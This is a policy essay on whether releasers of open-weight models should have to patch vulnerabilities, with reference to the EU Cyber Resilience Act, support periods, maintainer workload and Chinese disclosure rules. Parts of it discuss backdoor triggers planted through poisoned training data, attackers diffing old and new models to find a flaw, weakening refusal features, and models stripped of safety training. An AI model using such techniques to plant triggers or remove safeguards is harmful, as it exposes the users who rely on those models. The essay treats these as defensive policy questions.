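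Developers evidently keep libraries up to date but mostly leave a model alone once it works. The study tracked models by name, however, so it would have missed any releaser who replaced the files under the same name. Programs that fetch a model by name normally download whatever files are on its page at the time, so they would get the replacement without any change to their code. Replacing the files is the fastest way to distribute a fix, but it can change a product's behaviour without warning. A releaser that does this should announce the change and keep a version number, so that integrators can test first.

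Software updates also fail to reach many users. Weeks after curl fixed Zeisberg's bug, two released editions of Debian still had the vulnerable version. But Debian's maintainers could see from a public record which editions still needed the fix, and their users already had a tool to install it.

People still seem to choose superseded models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 58.7 million downloads of version 0.2 of Mistral's 7B chat model by 23 May 2026, and only 31.3 million of version 0.3. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads, and its May 2025 update had 8.8 million. These are totals since release, which favour the older version, so they do not prove that people still download it more often than the newer one.

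Download counts can overstate or understate how many users a flaw affects. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) reports that models from before 2023 still receive a disproportionate share of downloads, but that much of this comes from outdated software that loads them automatically and does nothing useful with them. Conversely, a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

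The same study shows that the distribution of models now depends heavily on people other than the releaser. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek, the leading original developer, had 9.6%. A releaser that wants a fix to spread quickly would do well to contact a few such groups first. It could not contact everyone, because Hugging Face alone had 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026).

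Even the easiest flaws to fix persist. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, many because their file formats can run hidden instructions. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in use in at least one project. One, a small model that classifies the mood of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 code repositories, and people had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which kept the unsafe format. Scanners raise many false alarms, so most of the flagged models may be harmless. Still, these projects kept using them while the warnings were public, which is a poor sign for harder fixes. Nguyen and colleagues also found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they examined, that developers checked where a model came from.

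### When a fix reveals the flaw

As with software, a published correction can help attackers exploit the old version. An attacker can't read the flaw from a change in billions of weights, but can run the old and new models on many of the same inputs and look for those where only the old one misbehaves. This search becomes much shorter if the releaser has said that the flaw concerns patients' emails.

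Some fixes reveal more about the flaw than others. A filter that blocks the trigger phrase contains the phrase, unless the releaser disguises it. A model retrained from scratch reveals the least, because it differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to the flaw. An add-on that strengthens refusals can show an attacker which internal feature to weaken. Han and Takahashi warn of this and cite earlier work in which researchers removed refusals this way, after which some of the Qwen models complied with up to about 80% of harmful requests.

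This is a reason to prepare the whole chain before publishing, not to withhold the fix. The releaser could give the main repackagers and known integrators the corrected model a few days early, then publish all versions together. Only people who update late or never would be left exposed, though on the evidence above they may be the majority.

### Willing users and people who misuse a model

When the people who need a fix want it, low uptake is disappointing, but the fix still helps those who receive it. The clinic's supplier wants a fix because its own patients are at risk, and if 30% of copies are corrected, the users of those copies are safer. Users also want a fix for a malicious loading script, and it protects those who install it even if others don't.

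Zingg and colleagues point out that misuse is different. Someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon has no reason to install an update that would make it refuse. Potential victims cannot install it, since they do not have the model. Even if 99% of users updated, the danger from anyone who did not would be unchanged. The releaser cannot force the update, and anyone who installed it by mistake could download the old version from a mirror.

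A fix for a jailbreak can still be worthwhile when someone willing to install it controls the misuser's access to the model. For example, a company that offers a public chatbot wants to stop its customers from extracting dangerous instructions. A filter or an improved model can do this because the customers have no access to the weights. A fix may also deter unskilled people who simply download the newest version, although Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

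A duty to repair can therefore be justified by the protection it gives users and integrators, even if many of them update late, but not as a way to stop a determined person with a private copy. To reduce the danger from such a person, the releaser has to act before publication, by changing what the model learns or deciding not to release it.

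## How long a releaser could support a model

A duty to repair a model for the users who want a fix also needs an end date. The CRA sets one through its support period, which applies to manufacturers but not stewards. Lawmakers creating a new duty for releasers would probably start from this rule.

### The five-year rule

Under Article 13(8), as published on cyberresilienceact.eu, the manufacturer sets the support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The manufacturer must consider what users can reasonably expect, the product's nature and purpose, and any EU law that determines its lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products, how long suppliers support the core components, and whether the operating environment will remain available. The period must be at least five years or, if the product is expected to be in use for less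 than that, match the expected use. The Commission can set a minimum for a product category if market data suggest that manufacturers are choosing inadequate periods.

Five years is therefore a minimum. In its *FAQs on the CRA*, the Commission expects longer periods for routers, operating systems and video-editing software. It accepts a shorter period only where the nature of the product justifies it, as with a contact-tracing app for a pandemic or antivirus software that stops working when the subscription ends.

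The test concerns how long a model is expected to be used, and a downloaded model keeps working after newer ones are released. A releaser who argues that its model will be obsolete within a year would therefore find it hard to show that the expected use is "demonstrably shorter" than five years, as the European Commission's draft guidance required. A special case in the FAQs might help more. If a manufacturer makes money from free and open-source software only by selling support subscriptions, the support period lasts as long as the customer's subscription.

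Article 13(9) separately requires each security update to stay available for ten years after it is issued, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. If a company releases a model in January 2028, supports it until January 2033 and publishes a corrected version in December 2032, it must keep that version available until December 2042, which is mostly a matter of storage.

When customers buy the product, they must also be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must notify them when that date arrives. A weight file cannot display a message, but the releaser could put the date in the configuration file so that programs that load the model could show a warning. A manufacturer that closes down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but nobody has to take over the support.

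### Supporting only the latest version

Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer repair only its newest substantially modified version, provided that users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without additional costs. The manufacturer's other duties still apply to the older versions, so it must have a disclosure policy and share information about vulnerabilities in them. Under the Commission's draft, it should also tell users who have not upgraded that repairs have stopped.

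Much depends on what counts as an additional cost. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the final guidance of July 2026, which gives as examples "mandatory purchases of new hardware, infrastructure replacement or fundamental changes to the operating environment". Ordinary testing and configuration do not count, according to the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK's summary, *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026).

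The Cybersecurity Coalition had feared that every bug fix would start another five years of support, but it reports that under the guidance, minor updates do not automatically do so. A security update is generally not a substantial modification, even if it involves large technical changes, as long as it keeps the product's purpose and adds no new risks.

SCHUTZWERK says a substantially modified version needs its own support period, but Addleshaw Goddard says a substantial modification doesn't automatically reset or extend the period and only requires the manufacturer to reassess it. The two statements are compatible if the reassessment can produce the old end date. A manufacturer that promised eight years of support in January 2028 and substantially modified the product in January 2030 would have six years left, which is above the minimum. If it had promised only five years, it would have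 three left and would normally have to extend the period.

### Is a successor model an update?

Some new versions of a model are clearly updates. If a releaser trains the clinic's model a little further to remove the hidden trigger and changes nothing else, it has issued a security update, and the original end date for support still applies.

A version with new abilities is harder to classify. Version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B chat model added function calling, which lets the model output a request for a program to carry out an action. The criteria in the Commission's draft include whether a change adds interfaces or makes new attacks possible, and function calling arguably does both. If so, version 0.3 would be a substantial modification with its own support period, even though it is numbered as a minor update.

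A new model family trained from scratch may share only its name and purpose with the old one. The CRA refers to later "versions of a software product", and a releaser could argue that a new chat model in the same series is the next version because people use it for the same things. An integrator could reply that none of the old weights remain. The integrator has the better argument on the technical facts, but the releaser's reading may serve the law's purpose because it gives users a maintained model to move to. Without that reading, the releaser could not use Article 13(10) and would have to repair every family for its full support period.

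Even on the releaser's reading, the successor has to be a practical replacement. Suppose the clinic's supplier runs a seven-billion-parameter model on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. If the smallest model in the new family has 12 billion parameters, its weights take up about 24 gigabytes at the same precision, and the supplier would have to buy a new card. The releaser would then have to keep repairing the old model. It could avoid this by offering the same sizes in every family, or perhaps by publishing a compressed version that fits the card and works equally well.

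Retesting is a less certain obstacle. The guidance treats testing after an update as normal work, but it assumes that the update leaves most of the program's behaviour unchanged. A new model may answer every prompt differently, so the clinic's supplier would have to check its letters again from scratch. A company that had fine-tuned the old model would also have to repeat the training, possibly on rented chips. That expense is more than people normally expect from a software update, so it could well count as an additional cost, though the Commission has not addressed the point.

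Releasing a successor model is also a poor way to deliver a single fix. The CRA requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so a releaser that can correct the old model should not make users accept a new one. If only retraining would work, the Commission's reasoning in the FAQs would allow a combined update. Its example is a PDF reader whose maker can fix a flawed file parser only by replacing it with one that behaves slightly differently.

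### Replacement and continued use

Releasers replace their models quickly. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Alibaba published Qwen 2 in June 2024, Qwen 2.5 that September and Qwen 3 in April 2025. The gaps range from three months to a year.

Users switch to new models more slowly than releasers publish them. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, tests other companies' models for use with its own products. Red Hat's *Validated models* lists Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in its May 2025 collection, although Google had already published Gemma 3 and Meta had published Llama 4. Companies were evidently still interested in the older models. Red Hat's *About model support levels* also lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 that turns sentences into numbers so that a program can compare their meanings.

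Lambert and Brand's download counts also suggest that people keep using superseded models, but these counts are less reliable. Nobody can yet observe five years of use for the large chat models, because Meta released the first Llama only in February 2023. The available evidence shows that use does not end when a successor appears, but it cannot show whether a typical model stays in use for three years or eight.

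### What suppliers promise today

The licences of open-weight models commit releasers to very little. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3, provides the work "as is" and does not require the releaser to update it. A releaser that wanted to promise support would have to do so elsewhere, for example in the model card.

Some companies sell support for models that others have released. Red Hat ships and supports both "validated" models, which it has fully benchmarked, and "enabled" models, which it has not. According to its *Predictable AI*, Red Hat scans and signs the packages that contain the models and uses the Safetensors format to avoid hidden code. These measures protect the files but don't change how a model behaves.

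Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, a commercial product that includes IBM's Granite models, also generally receives support only for its latest version. Red Hat expects customers to upgrade to that version for security and bug fixes, but it may issue critical fixes for older minor versions on request, at its discretion. Since April 2025, it has reported and fixed vulnerabilities with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more out of 10. The policy covers the whole software product, including the model, so it is weak evidence that anyone could support the weights in the same way.

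Ending support is much simpler for companies that run closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic shut off an old model after a promised notice period, so every customer has to move and no users remain who need support. Users of an open-weight model have no immediate reason to stop using it when support ends, and any flaw found later stays in their copies.

### How the load grows

A hypothetical company releases a new model family every six months, in six sizes, each with a base and a chat variant. That makes 12 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) per family. If the company supports each family for five years, it will eventually have ten families and 120 checkpoints under support. The number then stays level, because support for the oldest family ends as each new one is released.

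Counting every checkpoint separately has some legal basis. According to Orrick, the July guidance treats software variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products, although a manufacturer may reuse its risk assessment across similar ones. The count leaves out compressed copies, of which Red Hat lists three for Granite 3.1 8B Instruct. If every checkpoint had as many, the company would have 480 sets of weights to maintain.

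Now suppose that one of two flaws affects every family. The first is a hidden trigger from poisoned documents that the company used each time it trained a family. Testing a checkpoint for the trigger takes one hour, and correcting and retesting it takes 80. The second is a bug in the loading code. Each family has its own copy, which takes eight hours to repair. An advisory takes eight hours to write in either case.

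| What the company supports | Hours for the trigger | Hours for the loading bug |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in every family | 9,728 | 88 |
| Repairs for the latest family, advisories for all | 1,088 | 16 |
| Files and code in every family, advisories for all | 128 | 88 |
| Advisories only, for every family | 128 | 8 |

Full support would take one person nearly six years for a single trigger, assuming about 1,700 working hours a year and excluding the cost of chips. Supporting only the latest family would cut the total by 89%. Automation could also reduce the work, since the company might use one correction script for all model sizes, but it would still have to test every result.

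Advisories for the trigger still take 128 hours, because the company must test all 120 checkpoints to state accurately which are affected. Supporting the files and code adds no hours for the trigger and only 80 for the loading bug. Repairing old weights takes the most work, and the workload depends more on how many model families the company repairs than on how many years it answers reports.

### Fixed minimum, notice or declared period

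A fixed minimum would mainly protect integrators. If the clinic's supplier is a manufacturer, it must handle vulnerabilities in its whole program, including the model, normally for at least five years. If the releaser stops after one year, under the FAQs the supplier would have to replace the model or write its own patch. The supplier could replace or patch a small software library, but it cannot search the model's training data for the source of a trigger. Giving the releaser and the supplier the same minimum would keep the releaser involved for as long as the supplier needed it.

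However, a releaser may be unable to deliver five years of repairs at a reasonable price. By the fifth year, the people who trained the model may have left and the training code may no longer run on current machines. The Commission acknowledges similar difficulties in investigating software that was on the market before the CRA applied. Each checkpoint adds to the cost, so a company could comply by publishing fewer sizes, and it might drop the small ones that run on ordinary computers. The minimum is more realistic if a mitigation can satisfy it. The FAQs accept mitigation as a possible remedy, so a tested filter might be enough for a four-year-old model. In exceptional cases where nothing works, a manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product. For weights, this would stop only new downloads.

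Even a volunteer could write an end-of-support notice with almost no effort, and it would stop users from assuming that somebody was still reading reports. But a notice that appears only when support is about to end comes too late for an integrator that chose the model two years earlier. It also reaches only people who revisit the model's page. Notices for closed models work largely because a shutdown follows, but a releaser can't shut down copies of open weights that users have already downloaded.

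The remaining option is for the releaser to declare a support period when it publishes the model. Integrators could then plan around it, and the FAQs already suggest that manufacturers check how long a component's maker will support it. The weakness is that a releaser could declare a period of only one month. Integrators with five-year duties would have reason to prefer a longer period, but many will choose the most capable model they can afford, regardless of how long it will be supported.

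A declared support period therefore needs a minimum length, which can differ by task. Releasers could probably afford to issue advisories and repair files and code for five years. The duty to repair weights could end six months after the releaser offers a free successor that runs on the same hardware. That would give integrators as much time to test the successor as OpenAI's customers get before a model is shut down. If no such successor appeared, the duty would run until the declared date, which the releaser could postpone but not bring forward.

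## What the duties would do to non-commercial developers

A company can probably afford to issue advisories and repair files for five years, but many people who publish models earn nothing from them and have no staff to do this work.

University and non-profit labs train their own models, such as Ai2's OLMo. They have the training data and code, so they could investigate a hidden trigger, but the doctoral student who ran the training may have graduated by the time someone reports it. Individuals publish fine-tuned or compressed copies of other people's models, usually without access to the original training data. If the flaw comes from the original model, they can only warn their users and repeat their fine-tuning or compression once the original developer has fixed the model. Volunteers also maintain some of the programs that load and run models, where the flaws are ordinary software bugs.

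No reliable figure exists for non-commercial developers' share of published models. Hugging Face's count of public models does not separate companies from everyone else. The language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied in 2024 included about 175 copies for every original. Companies made some of those copies, but a duty on everyone who uploads a model would clearly cover far more people than a duty on those who train one from scratch.

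### What the surveys asked

The evidence on how such developers react to security law comes from ordinary software. In January 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts OpenSSF and many other open-source projects, surveyed 843 people about the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), recruiting them through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 42% were "not familiar at all" with the act and 24% were "slightly familiar". The combined share was 66%, compared with 62% of 685 respondents a year earlier.

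News coverage has made this result sound worse than it is. The Infosecurity Magazine headline *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) counts people who know a little about the law as unaware of it. OpenSSF's podcast summary, *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026), describes three-quarters of North American technology companies as "completely unaware", but only 52% of respondents in the United States and Canada chose "not familiar at all". The question did not measure readiness to comply. Chance could explain the rise from 62% to 66%, and Lawson suggests that the second survey reached people further from the foundation's usual audience.

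A separate part of the survey went to 109 non-commercial developers and asked whether the CRA made them reconsider contributing to open-source software.

| Answer | January 2025 (126 people) | January 2026 (109 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No, will continue as usual | 58% | 58% |
| Concerned, but will continue for now | 25% | 22% |
| Thinking about reducing or stopping | 5% | 6% |
| Don't know | 16% | 15% |

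(The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The 6% represents six or seven people. Neither this question nor the one about familiarity measures whether anyone has stopped publishing, rather than only thought about it. A developer who had already left would be unlikely to answer a survey for contributors. The results also concern software in general, and someone who uploads a fine-tuned model may feel differently.

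Some of the worry comes from confusion about the law. Of the 109 developers, 61% were unsure whether the CRA applied to their contributions and 13% believed it did. Even Mike Bursell, co-chair of OpenSSF's cyber policy group, mistakenly wrote in an explanatory article that a steward can be an individual, although the Act limits the role to legal persons. In 2026, 59% of the developers said that clear information would reassure them, down from 75% the year before, while the share who said their reassurance would depend on the guidance rose from 20% to 36%. The European Commission published its draft and final guidance after the survey closed, so the next survey should show whether it helped.

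### Unpaid security work

Some volunteers have cut back on security work, but they cite the amount of it rather than the CRA. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a free library that Apple, Google and Microsoft use to read XML, a common data format. In May 2025 he announced that he would no longer honour embargoes on security reports. He would make the reports public on arrival and treat them like any other bug, to be fixed when somebody had time.

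Brockmeier (2025) explains in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on security issues without pay. One researcher from a security company had asked him for a CVE number and the expected date of a patch, but did not offer a patch. The project's donation fund had received about $11,000, including $10,000 from Google. If "several hours" means five, a year of this work at $50 an hour, the wage Lawson uses in her estimates, would cost $13,000, which is more than the fund had ever received.

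Wellnhofer later stepped down altogether and left the library more or less unmaintained. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down* notes that he gave no reason. His earlier complaints were about wealthy companies that expected free work, so his departure is not evidence that the CRA drives developers away. It does show that a widely used project can depend on one unpaid person's willingness to maintain it.

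curl is better funded, since support contracts pay for Stenberg to work on it full time, but security reports have overwhelmed it too. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for reports, more than $100,000 in all for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, over 15% of reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in text that AI tools had produced and nobody had checked. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects one report that cited a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. According to LWN, he tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. The project ended its rewards on 31 January 2026.

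The reports then improved, which made the workload heavier. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. With twice as many reports and at least three times the share confirmed, real vulnerabilities were arriving at least six times as fast. Maintainers can close a false report once they have debunked it, but a real one needs a patch, an advisory and a conversation with the person who found it. By late May, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). In the 5 June 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg apologized for the other contributions he had not had time to review.

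During 2025, HackerOne's figures showed a sharp rise in reports to curl but little change for comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node. By April 2026, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Ruby, Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

AI companies now send bulk reports themselves. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes one email from Anthropic that listed 23 ordinary bugs and 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them low-severity. curl had asked for the scan. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). Many of those reports were only weeks old, so the share patched should rise.

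Two other figures need more caution. Lawson reports that the number of published CVEs across 14,204 open-source projects was 394% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose by only about a third, so much of the increase Lawson reports probably comes from scanning more projects or from counting the same vulnerability once for each project it affects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers that put the share of low-quality or AI-generated code submissions at about a quarter. That category includes good code written with AI and excludes vulnerability reports. However, the surveyed maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

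The volume of reports also makes embargoes harder to keep. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in April that handling so many reports privately was leading to accidental leaks. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley considered making reports public immediately so that more people could help. Dahlman (2026) objected in a reply under the same title that this would not reduce the workload and would only interrupt developers more often. Stanley decided to keep embargoes but discourage unnecessary ones.

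These accounts apply fully to volunteers who maintain model-loading programs, because they do the same work as curl's maintainers. They apply less well to people who publish models. curl has hundreds of thousands of lines of code where bugs could be, whereas a model release may contain a few short scripts or none. A small lab could still soon be in curl's position if it accepted every jailbreak as a vulnerability, but if its published policy excluded jailbreaks, it could close such reports with a standard reply.

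### How far the exemptions protect them

The CRA already exempts most non-commercial developers from any duties, and it exempts stewards from fines. Bursell points out that maintainers have no obligation, "legal or moral", to help the manufacturers who use their work. If lawmakers followed the CRA's approach when writing duties for model releasers, a student who posted a fine-tuned model would not risk action by the authorities.

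The student might still hear from companies. Of 219 manufacturers in Lawson's survey, 51% said they usually wait for the project to fix a vulnerability in an open-source component, and only 23% patch it themselves. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to report such flaws to the maintainers instead of just waiting for a fix. If forty products contain a university lab's model, the lab could get forty letters about the same trigger, each from a company under pressure to fix it.

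The lab can refuse to help. Brockmeier describes a proposal by Mike Hoye that projects publish "maintenance terms" disclaiming any promise about response times or disclosure schedules. A lab could put such terms in its model card. But refusing is hard for a lab that wants companies to adopt its model, perhaps because its next grant depends on showing that people use it.

Companies could also pay for the help they need, but curl's experience suggests that few will do so unprompted. When the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026, customers with support contracts could still reach Stenberg. He had thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but he reports that none did.

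Another weakness is that a lab that starts charging for a model can go from having no duties to having all of a manufacturer's duties at once, including the 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited flaws. Daniel Thompson, a software executive interviewed in Bressers (2026), *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*, considers the reporting duties manageable for companies. Filling in the form is not much work, but a lab of four people would have to arrange for someone to read urgent mail at weekends. The lab might sensibly turn down a small amount of income to avoid this, even if the money could have paid for security work.

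Grants should not cause the same problem, since company funding does not by itself make a project commercial. For the same reason, a lab should be able to accept cloud credits, which let it use a company's computers for free. That could change if the lab gave something in return. If a cloud company provided credits in exchange for a version of the lab's model that only its customers could use, the credits would look much more like payment. A lab might need to pay a lawyer to tell the two cases apart.

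Being exempt from fines also does not reduce the work. Of the 28 stewards who answered Lawson's survey, 17 had a policy for receiving and reporting security issues. When asked what they most needed to comply, half named money and 39% named legal help. The sample is too small to say much about stewards in general, but the Linux Foundation could easily reach well-organised ones, so smaller groups are probably less prepared.

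### What a small lab would spend

The following example estimates the burden of a minimal set of duties on a university lab that maintains four models and receives 20 reports a year. The lab offers a private reporting address, a policy, acknowledgements and notices, but no repairs. The assumptions are invented, except for the share of reports that are confirmed, 3 out of 20, which matches curl's.

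| Task | Assumption | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy and setting up the address | Once, from a template | 8 |
| Checking the mailbox | 15 minutes a week | 13 |
| Acknowledging reports | 20 reports, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Judging whether reports are valid | 20 reports, 3 hours each | 60 |
| Writing notices | 3 notices, 6 hours each | 18 |
| Total | | 104 |

The lab would spend 104 hours a year, or about two and a half working weeks, worth $5,200 at $50 an hour. More than half of that time would go to judging reports, and the estimate of three hours per report may be too low. Stenberg puts the time at "hours to days per issue". At eight hours per report, the total would rise to 204 hours.

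A duty to retrain would cost far more. Renting the chips to retrain a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $117,000 on the assumptions used earlier, as much as 22 years of the minimal duties. Many university labs train on computing time from a one-off grant and could not get it again. Even the cheaper method of training the existing weights a little further, at 80 hours per model for correction and testing, would take 320 hours if one trigger affected all four models, three times the yearly total for a single report. An individual who had only fine-tuned somebody else's model could not retrain the original because they would not have the training data.

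Software vulnerabilities usually take more work to understand than to fix. At curl, Stenberg says, understanding the report takes most of the time, and the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the vulnerability. With a model's weights, however, the fix is the expensive part. A duty only to answer reports and publish notices would therefore spare a small lab most of the expense that would make vulnerability handling unaffordable.

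The minimal duties take little time only when there are few reports. With 365 reports a year, close to curl's rate in May 2026, the same lab would need about 1,540 hours, nearly one full-time job. Most small labs will never have as many users as curl, but a model can become popular without any encouragement from its makers, and that would bring more reports.

Deadlines are a separate problem for volunteers. A strict requirement to acknowledge every report within five working days would have made curl's month off unlawful. curl's maintainers returned rested, and Stenberg said the break had virtually no downsides for them, though he could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. A fair rule would let a small releaser announce a pause on the model's page and name someone else to take urgent reports.

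### Ways to lighten the load

Lawmakers could exempt small releasers by setting a threshold, for example on revenue or training compute. A revenue threshold protects people who earn nothing and is easy to check, but it ignores how many users a flaw could harm. A compute threshold would exempt nearly every university. The seven-billion-parameter model above needed less than a hundredth of the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. However, although compute helps indicate what a model can do, it doesn't show how many clinics depend on it.

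Download counts come closer to measuring exposure, but automated systems inflate them, and a hobbyist whose model became popular would acquire duties without having chosen to. Thresholds make most sense for the most burdensome duties. A rule that only companies above a certain revenue must repair weights would remove the largest burden from everyone else. The threshold for providing a contact address and a notice could be much lower, because these take little effort.

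If hosting platforms gave every model page a private reporting form and a standard policy, the lab in the illustration would save most of the eight hours of setup. The form would have to work well, though. When curl ended its rewards, it moved its reports to GitHub's free tool, but it went back to HackerOne a month later. Stenberg complained that GitHub's tool sent the full text of confidential reports by email, gave the team no way to comment privately, and could not publish invalid reports.

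Screening reports would save much more time than a form would. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If a host screened reports for the lab and passed on only the three valid ones, the lab's total would fall from 104 hours to 49.

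Screening may be easier for open-weight models than for code. The host already has the files, so it could rerun the prompts in a report and return the report to the sender if the model did not behave as described. It would still need people to judge whether a reproducible behaviour mattered. Six projects are also very few compared with the millions of models on Hugging Face, so a host could start with the most downloaded models from non-commercial developers.

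A shared coordinator could also save work. If 200 individuals have fine-tuned copies of a model with a hidden trigger, a coordinator could investigate once and write one notice for all of them to display. But Stanley's account shows that even experienced coordinators can fall behind, and giving them more reports without more staff would only move the backlog from developers to coordinators.

Both screening and coordination therefore need money. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to help maintainers deal with the reports. The Atlantic Council calls this "a genuine start" and wants AI companies to do more, for example by having outside firms verify findings before maintainers see them. If the grants were spread evenly over the 12,863 projects whose security Lawson examined, each project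 would get about $970, or 19 hours of work. The grants are for open-source software, so a lab that publishes weights may not qualify.

Public funding would depend less on the companies whose tools produce many of the reports. The European Commission's planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument is part of an EU budget that starts in 2028, after the CRA's main duties take effect, and it is unclear whether models would be eligible. Whoever pays, a shared screening service would probably be a better use of a limited budget than small grants to individual labs, because it could check a flaw once for everyone whose model contains it.

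## Which releasers the duties could reach

A screening service can confirm a flaw, but it can't make a releaser in another country respond. The most capable open-weight models, and most of the popular ones, come from China. Many other models come from people who publish under only a username.

### Who publishes open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Amazon had released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

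Chinese models also lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 leading language models and assign each to the country where its releaser is headquartered. By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. In February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned versions were based on Chinese models.

An American organisation that publishes a model may not be its original developer. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article by Tencent's technology news service, summarises Hugging Face's review of the first seven months of 2026. The review found that most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in that period were adapted from Chinese ones. If such a model had a hidden trigger, the American publisher could post a warning, but the training data needed to investigate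 it would be in China.

Businesses outside China rely on these models too. Two US House committees investigated this use in 2026, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what companies told them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, and Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

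Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all-time downloads on its platform to individuals and to groups without a clear geographic base. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers do useful work, such as compressing models for laptops.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) studied copies of open-weight models whose publishers had deliberately removed the safety training. Between January 2024 and March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face published 3,471 such models, and at least 1,011 accounts repackaged them, on average 2.4 times each. About 61% of the original publishers had uploaded only one. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs found the models by keyword and used an AI model to classify them.

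However, a law would not need to reach every uploader. According to the Tencent article, 1.5% of Hugging Face's 2.96 million model repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. These repositories belong to a far smaller number of publishers.

### China's vulnerability rules

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect that September. A company in China that provides a network product, including software, must keep a channel open for vulnerability reports. When it learns of a vulnerability in its product, it must verify it, repair it promptly, and tell affected users how to protect themselves. It must also report the vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The ministry passes reports to the police ministry's cybersecurity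 centre and to China's national response team.

The rules do not mention AI models, so it is again uncertain whether weights are software. But they contain neither the CRA's definition of software as computer code nor its exemption for free software that nobody monetises. A bug in a model's loading code would very probably be covered. A hidden trigger might be, and a cautious company would report it, since it could be penalised for failing to report but not for reporting too much. On paper, Alibaba may therefore have a stricter duty to repair Qwen than a European company has to repair a model it publishes as a steward.

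Alibaba has reason to be cautious. In November 2021, an engineer at its cloud business found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used free logging library that is not an Alibaba product. The engineer reported it privately to the Apache project that maintains the library, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The following month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

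Security specialists outside China worry that the state uses the reports for attacks. In a 2023 Atlantic Council study, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports could pass from the ministry's system to China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that a rise in Chinese attacks using previously unknown vulnerabilities probably reflected the rules' first full year in effect. The timing fits but doesn't prove that any particular attack began with a mandatory report.

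Defenders of the rules can point out that other governments also demand early reports, but the EU's 24-hour deadline is shorter than China's. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to the EU's plan in an open letter, warning that dozens of agencies would learn of unpatched vulnerabilities and that some of those agencies might use them for surveillance. The United States has a formal process for deciding which vulnerabilities found by its own agencies to keep secret.

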